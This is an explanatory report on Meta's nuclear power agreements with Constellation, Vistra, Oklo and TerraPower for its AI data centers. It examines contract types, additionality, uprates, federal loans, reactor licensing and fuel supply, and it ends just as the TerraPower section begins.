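# Meta's nuclear power agreements for AI data centers, 2025–2026

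## How nuclear power contracts work, and Meta's first deal at Clinton, Illinois

Between June 2025 and January 2026, Meta signed agreements with four US energy companies (Constellation, Vistra, Oklo and TerraPower) covering up to about 7.7 gigawatts of nuclear capacity. About 3.3 gigawatts was already running when Meta signed. The rest depends on upgrades to existing plants and on reactors not yet built. Meta needs electricity for the data centers that train and run its AI models, and it has also committed to matching all its electricity use with clean and renewable energy. These capacity figures don't show exactly what Meta is buying, which determines how far the agreements serve either purpose.

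Meta's first nuclear agreement, dated 3 June 2025, covers a single reactor near Clinton, in central Illinois. Constellation, the largest operator of nuclear plants in the United States, owns the reactor.

### Power, energy and what a contract can cover

A power plant's size is given in megawatts (MW), which measure how fast it produces electricity, and 1,000 MW make one gigawatt (GW). A plant running at 1 MW for an hour produces one megawatt-hour (MWh) of energy. Constellation and Meta give Clinton's size as 1,121 MW. Because reactors stop for refueling and repairs, US nuclear plants typically produce about 92% of what they would if they ran nonstop. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, Clinton would therefore produce 1,121 × 8,760 × 0.92, or about 9 million MWh, which is 9 terawatt-hours (TWh). A very large data center that drew 1 GW around the clock would use 8.76 TWh a year, about as much as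 one reactor like Clinton produces.

Large customers usually buy electricity from a plant through a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract for its output. In a physical PPA, the electricity goes to the buyer. In a virtual PPA, the plant sells its electricity to the grid, and the buyer and plant settle the difference between the market price and an agreed price. In a hypothetical contract at $60 per MWh, the buyer would pay the plant $15 per MWh when the market price is $45, and the plant would pay the buyer $20 when it is $80. The plant earns $60 per MWh in either case, which makes it much easier for the owner to commit to repairs and upgrades that take decades to pay off.

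The buyer in a virtual PPA often wants the plant's clean energy attributes, which are tradable rights to claim that a given amount of electricity came from a source without carbon emissions. These rights are separate from the electricity, so once Meta holds the attribute for a megawatt-hour, the household that used it can no longer count it as clean. Plants can also sell capacity, a paid commitment to be available when the grid needs them. A contract may cover energy, attributes and capacity together, or only one of them, and a press release may give a number of megawatts without specifying which the contract covers.

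Location also matters because the two grid operators involved in Meta's deals with existing plants, PJM and MISO, run separate markets, and the transmission lines between them have limited capacity. PJM's territory stretches from the mid-Atlantic coast through Ohio to northern Illinois. MISO's covers much of the Midwest, including Clinton, and reaches south to Louisiana.

### Why Meta went looking for nuclear power

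On 3 December 2024, Meta announced a request for proposals, a formal invitation to developers to bid, for 1 to 4 GW of new nuclear capacity in the United States (*Accelerating the Next Wave of Nuclear to Power AI Innovation*, 2024). According to the trade publication ESG Dive, deliveries were to begin in the early 2030s, first proposals were due by 7 February 2025, and Meta preferred developers that could lower the cost per unit by building several. A spokesperson said that the projects would support Meta's data centers as a whole rather than particular sites.

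Meta says it values nuclear power as "reliable, firm electricity". Like a data center, a reactor runs through the night and through windless weeks, and it emits no carbon dioxide while running. By June 2025, Meta had received more than 50 qualified submissions for sites in over 20 states and had drawn up a shortlist. Its agreements with Vistra, Oklo and TerraPower followed in January 2026.

Prometheus, Meta's cluster of AI computers in New Albany, Ohio, shows the scale of the demand most clearly. Until about 2024 the site was a conventional data center that handled web traffic. *Inside Prometheus*, by four Meta engineers (Lee, Bayani and colleagues, 2026), describes what has replaced it as a "gigawatt-scale supercluster". In October 2026 the cluster held hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the processors that do most AI computing, spread over several buildings and wired to work as one machine.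 Meta had finished the first phase and used it to train its Muse models, and the company plans to expand the cluster to about a million GPUs.

O'Brien (2025) reported for the Associated Press, in *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta just inked a 20-year deal*, that Meta's more immediate plans relied on natural gas rather than new reactors. These plans included new gas plants in Louisiana for a large data center complex there. Nuclear plants supplied about 15% of the electricity that US data centers used at the time.

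### The Clinton agreement

The Clinton deal came from outside the request for proposals, which sought new plants; Clinton has been in commercial operation since 1987. In its announcement, Constellation (2025) described a 20-year PPA that begins in June 2027 and covers the output of the plant, 1,121 MW. Constellation will also add 30 MW through an uprate, an increase in an existing reactor's output through equipment upgrades and regulatory approval. Neither company has disclosed the price. (Some later documents date the deal to August 2025. That is when Constellation held an event at the plant to celebrate it.)

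The 1,121 MW in the contract probably includes the 30 MW uprate, though neither company has confirmed this. *Constellation and Meta PPA*, by the law firm Foley & Lardner, and Nuclear News' *NRC grants Clinton and Dresden license renewals* (2025) both give the plant's size as 1,092 MW, and adding 30 MW brings that to within one megawatt of the contract figure. But Constellation's *NRC Renews Operating Licenses for Clinton & Dresden* (2025) refers to "the 1,121-megawatt Clinton facility" as if it were already that size, and World Nuclear News' *Three Illinois reactors receive licence extensions* gives 1,062 MW net. Published ratings for one reactor often differ, because some subtract the electricity that the plant itself uses and some reflect summer conditions, when warm cooling water lowers output. Here they differ by 59 MW, almost twice the uprate, so comparing them cannot show for certain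 whether the uprate is included. The uncertainty matters little, since 30 MW is less than 3% of the total.

From June 2027, Meta will buy from Constellation the clean energy attributes of the electricity Clinton generates. The electricity itself will still go to customers on the local grid, in the part of MISO that covers central and southern Illinois. Meta's data centers will keep buying electricity from suppliers in their own regions, and Meta will count Clinton's attributes against that consumption when calculating whether it has matched 100% of its use with clean energy.

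Foley & Lardner therefore classify the contract as a virtual PPA, in which Meta buys attributes "rather than purchasing the energy itself". The companies have not published the terms, so it is not known whether Meta's payments vary with the market price, as in the $60 example above, or Meta pays a fixed amount for each attribute. Constellation called the contract a deal for Clinton's "full output" in its second-quarter 2025 results, which could be taken to include the plant's capacity, but its June announcement listed only the attributes as Meta's purchase.

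The contract therefore supplies no electricity to Prometheus, which is in another state and another grid region, PJM. It also does not give Meta an earlier grid connection or priority in a shortage. Clinton's annual output of 9 TWh would roughly match what a 1 GW data center consumes in a year, but the data center's operator would still need to secure 1 GW of physical supply.

### Would Clinton have closed?

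Constellation and Meta justify the deal mainly as a way to keep Clinton from closing. The plant had lost money for years, and its owner planned to close it in 2017. Illinois passed the Future Energy Jobs Act, which created zero emission credits. Through these credits, the state's electricity customers pay nuclear plants for carbon-free generation as part of their bills. The credits kept Clinton open, but they expire in May 2027. The plant's original operating license was due to expire a few weeks earlier, on 17 April 2027. Meta's payments begin in June 2027, and Constellation says that the contract "essentially replaces" the credits.

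Constellation relies on a study it commissioned from the Brattle Group, an economic consultancy, for the cost of losing the plant. In *Economic Impacts of Relicensing the Clinton Clean Energy Center (CCEC)*, Murphy and Chang compared a future in which the plant runs until 2046 with one in which it retires when the old license ends. They first used a model of the power system to work out what would replace Clinton in MISO and PJM. The model finds the cheapest mix of plants that can meet demand and comply with state climate laws. They then fed the resulting electricity prices and investments, along with the lost jobs and spending at the plant, into a model of the Illinois economy.

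In the scenario without Clinton, gas plants outside Illinois at first replace nearly all of the lost electricity, and renewables take over later. Carbon dioxide emissions are about 34 million metric tons higher over 20 years. Illinois has about 1,100 fewer jobs, including 600 at the plant, and loses a cumulative $15 billion in economic output, almost all of it in the seven counties around Clinton.

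These results look reasonable given the study's assumptions. Murphy and Chang assume that Clinton produces about 8 TWh a year, a little under the estimate above, so 34 million tons is about 0.2 tons per MWh. That is around half of what an efficient gas plant emits, as one would expect if gas replaces Clinton's output early on and renewables replace it later. Murphy and Chang neither adjust the dollar figures for inflation nor discount them, so losses in the 2040s look as large as losses now. A more serious limit is that the study assumes the plant would close, without estimating how likely that was.

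Yet the case for the deal depends on that likelihood. Energy analysts use "additionality" to mean whether a purchase causes electricity to be generated that otherwise would not have been. A company has a strong claim to additionality if it pays for a new wind farm that could not otherwise get financing, but almost none if it buys the attributes of a plant that would have run anyway, because that purchase changes who may claim the clean share without making the grid any cleaner.

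The Clinton contract appears to be one of the weak cases. About 97% of the 1,121 MW existed before Meta signed. If Meta's data centers add demand in Ohio or Louisiana and gas plants meet it, buying attributes from a reactor that has run in Illinois since 1987 does not reduce those emissions.

Meta argues that keeping an existing plant open "will have the same positive effect as adding new clean energy". The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Analyzes the Carbon Abatement Value of Existing Clean Energy Resources*, also prepared for Constellation, argues more generally that early retirements of nuclear plants could undo progress on emissions, especially while demand is surging. The reasoning is sound, because a megawatt-hour saved from closure is worth as much to the climate as a new one, but it applies only to the extent that the plant would otherwise have closed. The benefit therefore has to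 be scaled by how much the contract lowered the chance of closure. If Meta's contract lowered it by 50 percentage points, it preserved about 545 MW in expectation and avoided 17 million tons of carbon dioxide. If it lowered the chance by 10 points, the figures are about 109 MW and 3.4 million tons. The uprate adds to these benefits if Constellation would not have carried it out anyway.

No one has published an estimate of how likely Clinton was to close at 2025 power prices, and making one would require the plant's cost data, which are private. The indirect evidence mostly suggests that its owner meant to keep it open.

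Constellation decided to seek a longer license for Clinton well before its deal with Meta. It announced the plan in autumn 2022, according to Nuclear News' *Constellation planning license renewals for Clinton, Dresden* (2022). It filed the application on 14 February 2024 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *NRC Makes Available Clinton Power Station License Renewal Application*, 2024), almost 16 months before the Meta deal. Constellation presented the filing as the latest in a series of investments in growth, which suggests it did not expect to close the plant.

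Congress also created a federal tax credit for existing nuclear plants in 2022. It runs through 2032, five years past the end of the Illinois credits, according to Nuclear News, and it shrinks as a plant's revenue per megawatt-hour rises. The Henry Fund (2026), a student-run investment fund at the University of Iowa, puts Constellation's net income from such subsidies at $2.03 billion in 2024 and only $195 million in 2025. Power prices had probably risen far enough for Constellation's reactors to need little of the credit. The fund attributes the drop to a wind-down of the credit, but the credit has years left to run. These figures cover the whole fleet, most of which sells into PJM, and Clinton may have been doing worse than average. It has only one reactor, so it has fewer megawatt-hours over which to spread its fixed costs.

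Without Meta, Clinton could well have found another buyer. Nuclear News' *Second-quarter updates from Constellation* reports that Constellation signed several contracts of 15 to 20 years for nuclear output in 2026, including one with Walmart for 176 MW from Dresden, another Illinois plant. Deals like Meta's may have helped create that market, however. Illinois, which had rescued Clinton once, might also have done so again. In that case, Meta's contract mainly benefits the Illinois customers who would otherwise have kept paying to support the plant.

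The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US commercial reactors, renewed Clinton's license on 16 December 2025, allowing the plant to run until 17 April 2047. But when Constellation announced the renewal, it said that "actual operation is contingent on each plant's financial viability", and that the Meta contract had made Clinton secure. Nuclear News likewise described the plant's viability as "once uncertain". Constellation has an obvious interest in saying this, but low power prices did nearly close Clinton in 2017, and prices can fall again.

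Closure in 2027 looks unlikely, and 10 percentage points is probably a better estimate than 50. The case for additionality is stronger for later years. The federal credit ends after 2032, and without a long-term contract Clinton would then face about 14 years of market prices with no support. Meta's contract covers nearly all of that period. It is best understood as insurance against a closure that was unlikely at first and harder to rule out later. The figure of 34 million tons greatly overstates the contract's effect because it assumes that the plant would certainly have shut at once.

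### The uprate and a possible new reactor

The 30 MW uprate is the only part of the deal that would add new electricity to the grid, about 0.24 TWh a year. Constellation has not publicly given a completion date. An operator can carry out an uprate either by running the reactor hotter or by getting more electricity from the same heat, for instance with a better turbine. The renewed license caps the reactor's heat output at 3,473 MW, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Constellation Energy Generation, LLC; Clinton Power Station, Unit 1; License Renewal* (2025), and exceeding that would require further approval.

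A federal loan may help pay for the work. In late October 2026 the government offered Constellation up to $5 billion for uprates and modernization at eight plants, including Clinton, which together would add nearly 1.1 GW. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces $5 Billion Loan to Boost Nuclear Power* (2026) lists technical, legal, environmental and financial requirements that Constellation must meet before it receives any money. According to World Nuclear News' *US government loan to support Constellation uprates* (2026), the commitment is not in itself a final decision by Constellation to go ahead with any individual uprate.

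According to the same report, Constellation's recent 20-year agreements with Google and Amazon have led it to plan more than $7 billion of investment in about 1,080 MW of additional nuclear capacity. That is about 36 times the capacity supported by Meta's long-term agreement with Constellation, which is only 30 MW.

A new reactor at Clinton would change this, but for now it is only a possibility. The site has an early site permit, which is the NRC's approval of a location for a reactor before anyone has applied to build one. In June 2025 Constellation said it was evaluating whether to extend this permit or apply for a construction permit, with the aim of developing an advanced or small modular reactor. It named no design, date or customer, and neither its December 2025 license announcement nor the government's October 2026 loan announcement mentions a new reactor at the site.

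## The Vistra deal: three running plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania

On 9 January 2026, seven months after the Clinton deal, Meta and the Texas power company Vistra announced 20-year PPAs covering 2,609 MW at three nuclear plants. The deal is more than twice the size of Clinton's. All three plants are in PJM, the same grid region as Prometheus. About 2,176 MW was already running. The other 433 MW will come from uprates, so new capacity makes up about 17% of the deal, compared with less than 3% at Clinton.

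### What Meta buys at each plant

According to Vistra (2026), Meta is buying all the existing output of the two Ohio plants, Perry and Davis-Besse, plus their uprates. At Beaver Valley in Pennsylvania, it is buying only the uprate, which is 140 MW according to DiGangi (2026) in *DOE intends to loan Vistra $4.2B for nuclear fleet improvements*. That leaves 293 MW of uprates for the Ohio plants, but Vistra did not give a figure for each plant in its announcement.

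| Plant | Capacity in January 2026 | Existing output Meta buys | Uprate | License runs to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perry, Ohio | 1,268 MW | 1,268 MW | Part of 293 MW | 2046 |
| Davis-Besse, Ohio | 908 MW | 908 MW | Part of 293 MW | 2037 |
| Beaver Valley, Pennsylvania (two reactors) | 1,872 MW | None | 140 MW | 2036 and 2047 |

The uprates would add about 11% to the three plants' combined capacity of 4,048 MW, although Vistra has also described the increase as 15%.

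Meta presents the deal as a result of its request for proposals. Meta asked for new nuclear capacity in that request, but 83% of what it is buying from Vistra already existed.

### How the contract differs from Clinton's

Meta is buying energy and capacity from Vistra, whereas at Clinton it is buying clean energy attributes. Vistra doesn't list such attributes separately, but it calls the purchase "zero-carbon energy", and Meta would need the attributes to count the plants toward its clean energy goal.

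The difference is mainly financial, because the electricity will still go to the PJM grid for all customers. In February 2026 Stacey Doré, Vistra's chief strategy officer, told investors that the deal is "not tied to colocation or to any particular load" (AllMind's *VST Q4 2025 Earnings Call*). Colocation means building a data center beside a power plant and drawing electricity directly from it, as Amazon plans to do at Vistra's Comanche Peak plant in Texas. Meta says only that the projects will deliver power to "the grids that support our operations", including Prometheus. Meta still has to arrange grid connections for its data centers separately, as it does with Clinton.

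The deal probably protects Meta against rising electricity prices. Its Ohio data centers buy electricity in the same market where Perry and Davis-Besse sell it. If the market price rises from $50 to $80 per megawatt-hour, Meta pays $30 more for each megawatt-hour its data centers use, but each megawatt-hour it has under contract is also worth $30 more.

Capacity works much the same way. Electricity suppliers in PJM must pay for enough capacity to cover their customers' peak demand, and they pass on the cost. If the price of capacity rises by $100 per megawatt per day, a 1,000 MW data center costs about $36.5 million more a year to supply. Already holding 1,000 MW of capacity at a fixed price roughly offsets that increase for the buyer. The Clinton contract doesn't protect an Ohio data center in this way because the plant is in another market.

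All of this assumes that Meta pays Vistra a price that doesn't follow the market, but the companies have not published the terms. The protection would also be imperfect because prices vary within PJM when transmission lines are congested.

### How an uprate works, and why it takes years

A reactor's heat makes steam, which drives a turbine and generator. Perry's license caps its heat output at 3,758 MW, according to the NRC's *Perry Nuclear Power Plant, Unit No. 1* (2026), and about a third of that becomes electricity. As at Clinton, a better turbine can add a little electrical output within the cap, but a large uprate usually requires more heat, and the NRC must amend the license to allow it.

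The NRC (2025) distinguishes three types of uprate:

- A measurement uncertainty recapture uprate adds less than 2%. Operators run a reactor slightly below its limit because they cannot measure its heat output exactly, and more precise instruments let them run closer to it.
- A stretch uprate adds up to about 7% by using spare margin in the plant's original design. It usually requires few major equipment changes.
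- An extended uprate can add as much as 20%, but the owner generally has to replace or modify large equipment such as turbines, pumps and transformers.

The uprates at the two Ohio plants average about 13% of existing output. Unless better turbines provide an unusually large share of the increase, at least one of the plants will probably need an extended uprate. Nuclear Engineering International notes that Perry's current rating already includes an earlier uprate, so Vistra may have less room for an easy increase there.

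For an uprate of this size, engineers must show that the plant would stay within its safety limits at the higher power, even in an accident such as a broken coolant pipe, when a more powerful core leaves more heat to remove. The NRC then reviews the analysis. Manufacturers can take years to deliver the largest components, and workers can install many of them only while the reactor is shut down for refueling, typically every 18 to 24 months. If the work needs two or three of these shutdowns, installation alone takes several years. The local grid must also be able to carry the extra output.

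Vistra expects the uprate projects to take about nine years, with most of the spending after 2028. World Nuclear News' *Amazon and Meta agreements boost Vistra nuclear plants* gives the schedule that chief executive Jim Burke described to investors in February 2026. Meta will start buying existing output from Perry in December 2026 and from Davis-Besse in December 2027. The deal adds no generating capacity to the grid until Perry's uprate, which is due in 2031, almost five years after Meta's purchases begin. Vistra then plans to complete one more uprate each year, finishing the fourth in 2034.

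As of 5 December 2026, there was no public report that the Perry deliveries had begun. Vistra still seemed to expect them to start on time, since its November forecast of 2027 earnings included the Perry contract (Ryder, 2026, *Vistra Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*). The start will be hard to see from outside because the plant will run as before and only the payments will change.

### The federal loan

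On 5 October 2026 the US Department of Energy conditionally committed to lend Vistra up to $4.2 billion for uprates and modernization at the three plants (*Energy Department Announces $4.2 Billion Investment to Boost Nuclear Power*, 2026). The department expects the projects to add 433 MW, preserve nearly 4 GW of existing capacity and support 20 years of operation beyond the current licenses. Vistra must meet technical, legal, environmental and financial conditions before the department signs the final documents and releases any money.

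Without a breakdown of the spending, the cost of the 433 MW of uprates is unknown. Dividing the maximum loan of $4.2 billion by 433 MW gives about $9.7 million per megawatt, but part of the loan is for modernization that the plants may need in order to keep running, whether or not they produce more power. Dividing it by all 4,481 MW that the plants would have after the uprates gives about $0.9 million per megawatt. Neither figure is a real cost estimate, also because Vistra may borrow less than the maximum or add its own money, and the commitment includes an option to finance uprates at Comanche Peak.

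The government's offer of billions of dollars in credit also complicates claims that two Pennsylvania state representatives made nine months earlier, in Vistra's press release announcing the deal. Josh Kail called it a "smart, private investment" that would not shift the burden to taxpayers, and Rob Matzie said it would not add costs to taxpayers.

If Vistra repays the government loan with interest, taxpayers may lose little or nothing, but they take on the risk that it won't. Meta's long-term payments make default less likely. Vistra benefits if the government charges a lower interest rate than private lenders would. On a balance of $4.2 billion, each percentage point saves about $42 million a year. If the loan goes ahead, the project will be privately owned, with a private customer and partly public financing.

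### Would the plants have closed, and would Vistra have expanded them anyway?

FirstEnergy, a former owner, had planned to retire Perry and Davis-Besse early, according to Nuclear News' *The Meta-Vistra deal* (2026). Doré says all three plants were "on a path to retirement" as recently as 2020. Ohio passed a subsidy for the two Ohio plants in 2019 but repealed it in 2021 after a bribery scandal. The plants kept running without it.

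The danger that the plants would close had mostly passed by the time Meta signed. Vistra agreed in March 2023 to buy their owner, Energy Harbor, and completed the purchase about a year later. Energy Harbor applied in July 2023 to extend Perry's license, as Nuclear News' *Vistra’s Perry nuclear plant approved for license renewal* reports, and the NRC approved the extension in July 2025, six months before the Meta deal. A company that expected to close the plants soon would have had little reason to make these investments. Prices have since moved further in Vistra's favor. Burke said in November 2026 that forward prices in PJM, at which traders buy and sell electricity for later delivery, had risen.

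Vistra told investors that the contracts for existing output would require no additional spending. The contracts raise and stabilize its income, but they don't fund a specific project that Perry and Davis-Besse needed to avoid shutting in the next few years. Other large customers were also interested in Vistra's plants, so it might well have found another buyer.

The deal could do more to preserve generating capacity in the 2030s and 2040s. A 20-year contract starting in December 2027 would run until late 2047, but Davis-Besse's license ends in 2037. Vistra can deliver the plant's power for roughly the last ten years only if the NRC renews the license again. Vistra says that Meta's commitment gives it the certainty to apply for 20-year license extensions at all three plants, which would let them run into the 2050s and 2060s. If Davis-Besse would otherwise have closed in 2037, Meta's contract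 could preserve its 908 MW for another 20 years.

Vistra had begun planning further license renewals before the deal, although its January announcement said it would "now begin planning" them at all three plants. Five days later, Vistra vice president David Kruegel sent the NRC a letter, *Notice of Intent to Pursue Subsequent License Renewal Applications* (Kruegel, 2026), giving application dates of 2027 for Perry, 2028 for Beaver Valley and 2029 for Davis-Besse. He noted that Vistra had told the NRC in November 2024 that it intended to apply for two plants, which it did not name at the time, and he added a third.

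So Vistra was already preparing to extend two of the three plants 14 months before it announced the Meta deal. Kruegel did not say which plant was the addition. If it was Davis-Besse, Meta's contract may have made a real difference to the plant's future. If it was Perry, whose license already runs to 2046, any effect on closure would come much later. An advance notice doesn't commit a company to apply, so Meta's money may still have made all three applications more certain.

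The uprates are the strongest part of the deal. They would produce about 3.5 TWh a year, compared with about 17.5 TWh from the existing output Meta is buying. Vistra has to spend on them for years before earning anything back, and it requires a return in the mid-teens (percent a year, after counting borrowed money) on such projects. A guaranteed buyer makes that return much easier to achieve. By comparison, Vistra sees room for about 200 MW of uprates at Comanche Peak, but in February 2026 a Vistra executive called them a "future opportunity" that still needed work. High demand for electricity had evidently not been enough for Vistra to commit to every available uprate.

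Some of the 433 MW of uprates might have gone ahead without Meta, particularly with a federal loan and higher PJM prices. The uprates also depend on the license renewals. Without renewal, Beaver Valley's older reactor would have at most four years to use its extra capacity before its license ends in 2036, and Davis-Besse would have at most five. That is unlikely to justify the expense. It seems reasonable to credit Meta with much of the new capacity, but only a small part of the 2,176 MW that already existed.

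### The effect on other PJM customers

Because the plants will keep supplying the grid, the contract takes no electricity away from other PJM customers. But data centers add demand, and when demand grows faster than supply, PJM has to use more expensive plants, which raises prices for households, businesses and the data centers. A technology company that contracts for existing output may cover its own consumption on paper without easing the region's electricity shortage.

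This is why some people want large new customers to bring their own generation. Angie Storozynski, an analyst at the investment firm Seaport, asked Vistra about that debate in February 2026. Doré replied that technology companies were clearly interested in existing plants, and called the Meta deal "a very thoughtful approach" because it combines existing output with support for uprates. Vistra also argues that uprates add capacity faster and more cheaply than new plants because they use existing sites and equipment.

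Long-term contracts may also affect who bears the risk of higher prices. If Meta has fixed its price for 2,176 MW, it has protection that most households don't. Retail suppliers and other businesses that might have wanted a similar contract with Perry or Davis-Besse must look elsewhere, and they may pay more as fewer plants remain uncontracted. The size of this effect depends on how Vistra would otherwise have sold the output, which is not public.

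Control of these plants was a concern before the Meta deal. In 2023 PJM's independent market monitor, Monitoring Analytics, and the US Justice Department raised concerns about the market power Vistra would gain by buying Energy Harbor, according to Nuclear News' *U.S. nuclear capacity factors*. Vistra offered to sell two other generating assets in response. The objection was to one company owning so many power plants, whereas the Meta deal involves one customer buying so much of their output.

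Meta says it pays the full cost of the energy its data centers use, so consumers pay none of it. This addresses the charge that other customers subsidize Meta's electricity bill, but not the complaint about market prices. Even if a company pays its own bill in full, adding a gigawatt of demand can raise prices for everyone else.

Meta's other reply is that consumers will benefit from the larger supply the uprates provide. This is a better argument, since an extra 433 MW should lower prices somewhat, but the uprates will come late. Burke expects data centers to begin tightening the market noticeably in late 2027 or early 2028, more than three years before the first uprate and about seven before the last. Even when complete, the uprates will supply less than half the electricity that a 1 GW data center would use running around the clock.

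## The Oklo and TerraPower deals: reactors not yet built

On the day of the Vistra announcement, Meta announced agreements with Oklo and TerraPower, two companies developing new types of reactor. Their plants could add nearly 4 GW to the grid, about nine times as much as the Vista uprates. All of that capacity would be new, so the case for additionality is much stronger than for Meta's purchases from existing plants. But neither company has finished a power plant, and Meta's firm commitments appear to cover much less than 4 GW.

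| Reactors | Capacity | Target date | What Meta provides or receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oklo, first phase (two reactors) | 150 MW | About 2030 | Prepayment for power |
| Oklo, later phases (about 14) | Up to 1,050 MW | 2034 | Nothing announced beyond the prepayment |
| TerraPower, first two | 690 MW | 2032 at the earliest | Funding for early development |
| TerraPower, up to six more | About 2,070 MW | 2035 | Rights to the energy |

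### How Meta's prepayment to Oklo works

Oklo plans to own and run its plants and sell the electricity. A developer can often borrow against a signed PPA, but lenders are wary of a reactor that no one has built. Oklo also has to order fuel and large components years before it can sell any electricity. Meta's agreement eases this problem by having Meta pay for some of the power early. Oklo's *Aurora powerhouse project in Pike County, Ohio* describes "a mechanism for Meta to prepay for power" and says the company will spend the money on nuclear fuel and the first phase of the project.

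Meta presumably gets its prepayment back as electricity if the plants run, but it could lose some or all of the money if Oklo never builds them, depending on the refund terms. Neither Meta's announcement nor Oklo's summary of the project gives the amount. They also don't specify whether Meta can withdraw, or what would happen to the prepayment if it did.

In its annual report to investors, *Form 10-K* (2026), Oklo calls the Meta deal a "prepayment agreement", whereas it describes its arrangements with several other possible customers as non-binding letters of intent. Oklo has also begun to rely on Meta's money to buy fuel. The prepayment therefore looks like a real commitment, but it doesn't mean Meta must buy 1.2 GW, which is the maximum. The first phase is only 150 MW, from two reactors, according to MarketBeat's *Oklo Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*.

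### The plan for Pike County

In December 2025 Oklo bought land in Pike County, in southern Ohio, near a former government uranium enrichment plant. The site covers 206 acres, according to Oklo's April fact sheet (Oklo, 2026). The campus would feed the PJM grid, as the Vistra plants do. Generating 1.2 GW would take as many as 16 reactors if each has the same 75 MW rating as Oklo's first one in Idaho, according to Nuclear News' *Meta’s new nuclear deals with Oklo and TerraPower* (2026).

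Oklo wants the first phase running in about 2030 and the whole campus by 2034. After the first two reactors, it would have to finish 14 more in about four years, or one every three to four months.

Press coverage in August 2026 said Oklo would break ground in Ohio in 2028. Oklo's own documents do not confirm that date. In its July fact sheet, Oklo (2026) says only that site development and pre-construction begin in 2026. A 2028 groundbreaking is compatible with that schedule, because pre-construction means work such as drilling to test the soil and rock. But if the 2028 date is right, Oklo would have to build the first Ohio reactors at least as fast as it hopes to build the one in Idaho, where it broke ground in September 2025 and aims to finish in 2028.

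### The Aurora reactor

The Aurora is a fast reactor cooled by liquid sodium. In an ordinary US reactor, water carries heat away from the fuel and slows the neutrons, which makes them more likely to split uranium atoms. A fast reactor keeps its neutrons at high speed, so it needs a coolant that barely slows them, such as sodium. Sodium also stays liquid far above water's boiling point, so the reactor can run hot without the thick, high-pressure vessel that a water-cooled reactor requires. But sodium burns in air and reacts violently with water.

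Fast neutrons are less likely to split an atom, so the fuel needs more uranium-235, the type of uranium that splits easily. Ordinary reactor fuel contains up to 5% uranium-235. Oklo's Aurora and TerraPower's Natrium both need high-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU), which contains between 5% and 20%.

Some descriptions of the Aurora are out of date. World Nuclear News' *Centrus, Oklo deal secures fuel for Ohio reactor deployment* (2026) describes heat pipes that carry heat from the core to a system that generates electricity with carbon dioxide instead of steam. That design appears to be an earlier and much smaller version. The Idaho plant will use a conventional steam turbine, which Siemens Energy was already making in Germany in June (Patel, *In a First for Advanced Nuclear*, POWER magazine, 2026).

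Oklo bases the design on the Experimental Breeder Reactor-II, a sodium-cooled reactor that the US government ran in Idaho for 30 years. That reactor's record is good evidence that the physics works and that careful operators can handle the sodium, but weaker evidence about cost, because a government laboratory did not have to sell power at a competitive price.

### Licensing and the first reactor in Idaho

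In 2022, the NRC denied Oklo's only full license application because Oklo had not supplied enough information about possible accidents and safety systems. The NRC did not find the reactor unsafe, and Oklo was free to apply again. That application was for a 1.5 MW reactor. When Oklo first announced plans for southern Ohio in 2023, it proposed two 15 MW reactors. The current design is 75 MW, 50 times the size of the one the NRC turned down, so Oklo has to redo much of the safety analysis.

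Oklo has taken a different route to authorization for its Idaho reactor, Aurora-INL. The plant is on Department of Energy land at Idaho National Laboratory and is part of the department's Reactor Pilot Program, in which the department itself authorizes new reactors. Authorization takes five steps. The department approved the first, an agreement on the approach to safety, early in 2026. Oklo's July fact sheet dates the second, a preliminary safety analysis that allows assembly to start, to June 2026. The remaining three are a full safety analysis, readiness reviews and approval to start up.

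This route may be faster, but it probably won't be enough for Ohio, where Oklo owns the land and wants to sell power commercially for decades. Plants like that ordinarily need NRC licenses. Oklo has completed a preliminary NRC check of its readiness to apply for a license for Aurora-INL and reports no significant gaps. Its July fact sheet lists no license application for Ohio.

Oklo did start a different reactor in 2026. Patel (2026), in *Oklo’s Groves Becomes Fifth DOE Pilot Reactor to Reach Criticality*, reported in early August that Groves, the company's small test reactor in Texas, had achieved a self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Oklo had aimed for 4 July, and a delay of about a month is very short by the industry's standards. However, Groves is a test of equipment for making medical and industrial isotopes. It produces essentially no power, and Oklo's isotope reactors use water and ordinary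 fuel rather than sodium and HALEU. Groves shows that Oklo can get a simple reactor through the Department of Energy's process quickly, but it is very little help in predicting how long an Aurora will take.

The target date for Aurora-INL, Oklo's Idaho reactor, has slipped to 2028. In September 2025, chief executive Jacob DeWitte expected one of Oklo's three pilot reactors, which include Aurora-INL, by mid-2026 and the other two by 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oklo Targets Mid-2026 Start for US Nuclear Reactor, CEO Says* (2025). Oklo calls the 2028 date "ambitious" in its annual report.

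### Fuel for Ohio

Oklo has fuel for Aurora-INL because the government awarded it five metric tons of HALEU recovered from an old experimental reactor, but that isn't enough for a fleet of reactors.

On 12 November 2026 Oklo signed contracts with Centrus Energy, a uranium enrichment company whose plant is also in Pike County. Oklo (2026) says the contracts cover enough HALEU to fuel up to five Auroras for several years, with deliveries starting in 2029. Centrus still has to build much of the capacity to produce it. Meta's prepayment supports Oklo's purchase, and Oklo's prepayments to Centrus help pay for the new centrifuges. So some of Meta's money goes, directly or indirectly, into the enrichment plant several years before Meta gets any electricity.

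The contracts cover fuel for five 75 MW reactors, which total 375 MW, or 31% of the planned campus. Meta's share is smaller because the contracts also cover refueling in Idaho and other future Auroras. The fuel should be enough for the 150 MW first phase, but at least 11 of the 16 Ohio reactors have no fuel under these contracts.

The timing is also tight. Centrifuges produce uranium as a gas, which must be converted to metal and made into fuel assemblies before Oklo can load a reactor. Oklo is building a small fabrication plant in Idaho for the recovered fuel, but is still planning a commercial-scale one. If Centrus delivers on time in 2029, Oklo has perhaps a year to fabricate the fuel, load it and test the first Ohio reactor. A delay in enrichment or fabrication would push back the 2030 date, even if Oklo finished the reactor on schedule.

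Oklo also hopes to recycle used fuel in Tennessee and to use surplus government plutonium. It completed a related experiment on plutonium with Los Alamos National Laboratory in December 2025, but said on its second-quarter 2026 earnings call that it was still negotiating with the Department of Energy over when it would receive any plutonium (StatementDog transcript). These fuel sources may matter for the later reactors but are unlikely to help the first ones.

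### What TerraPower offers Meta

TerraPower, which Bill Gates helped found, is further along in building its reactor, Natrium. Natrium is larger than the Aurora but also uses sodium as a coolant. Each Natrium reactor is designed to produce 345 MW.

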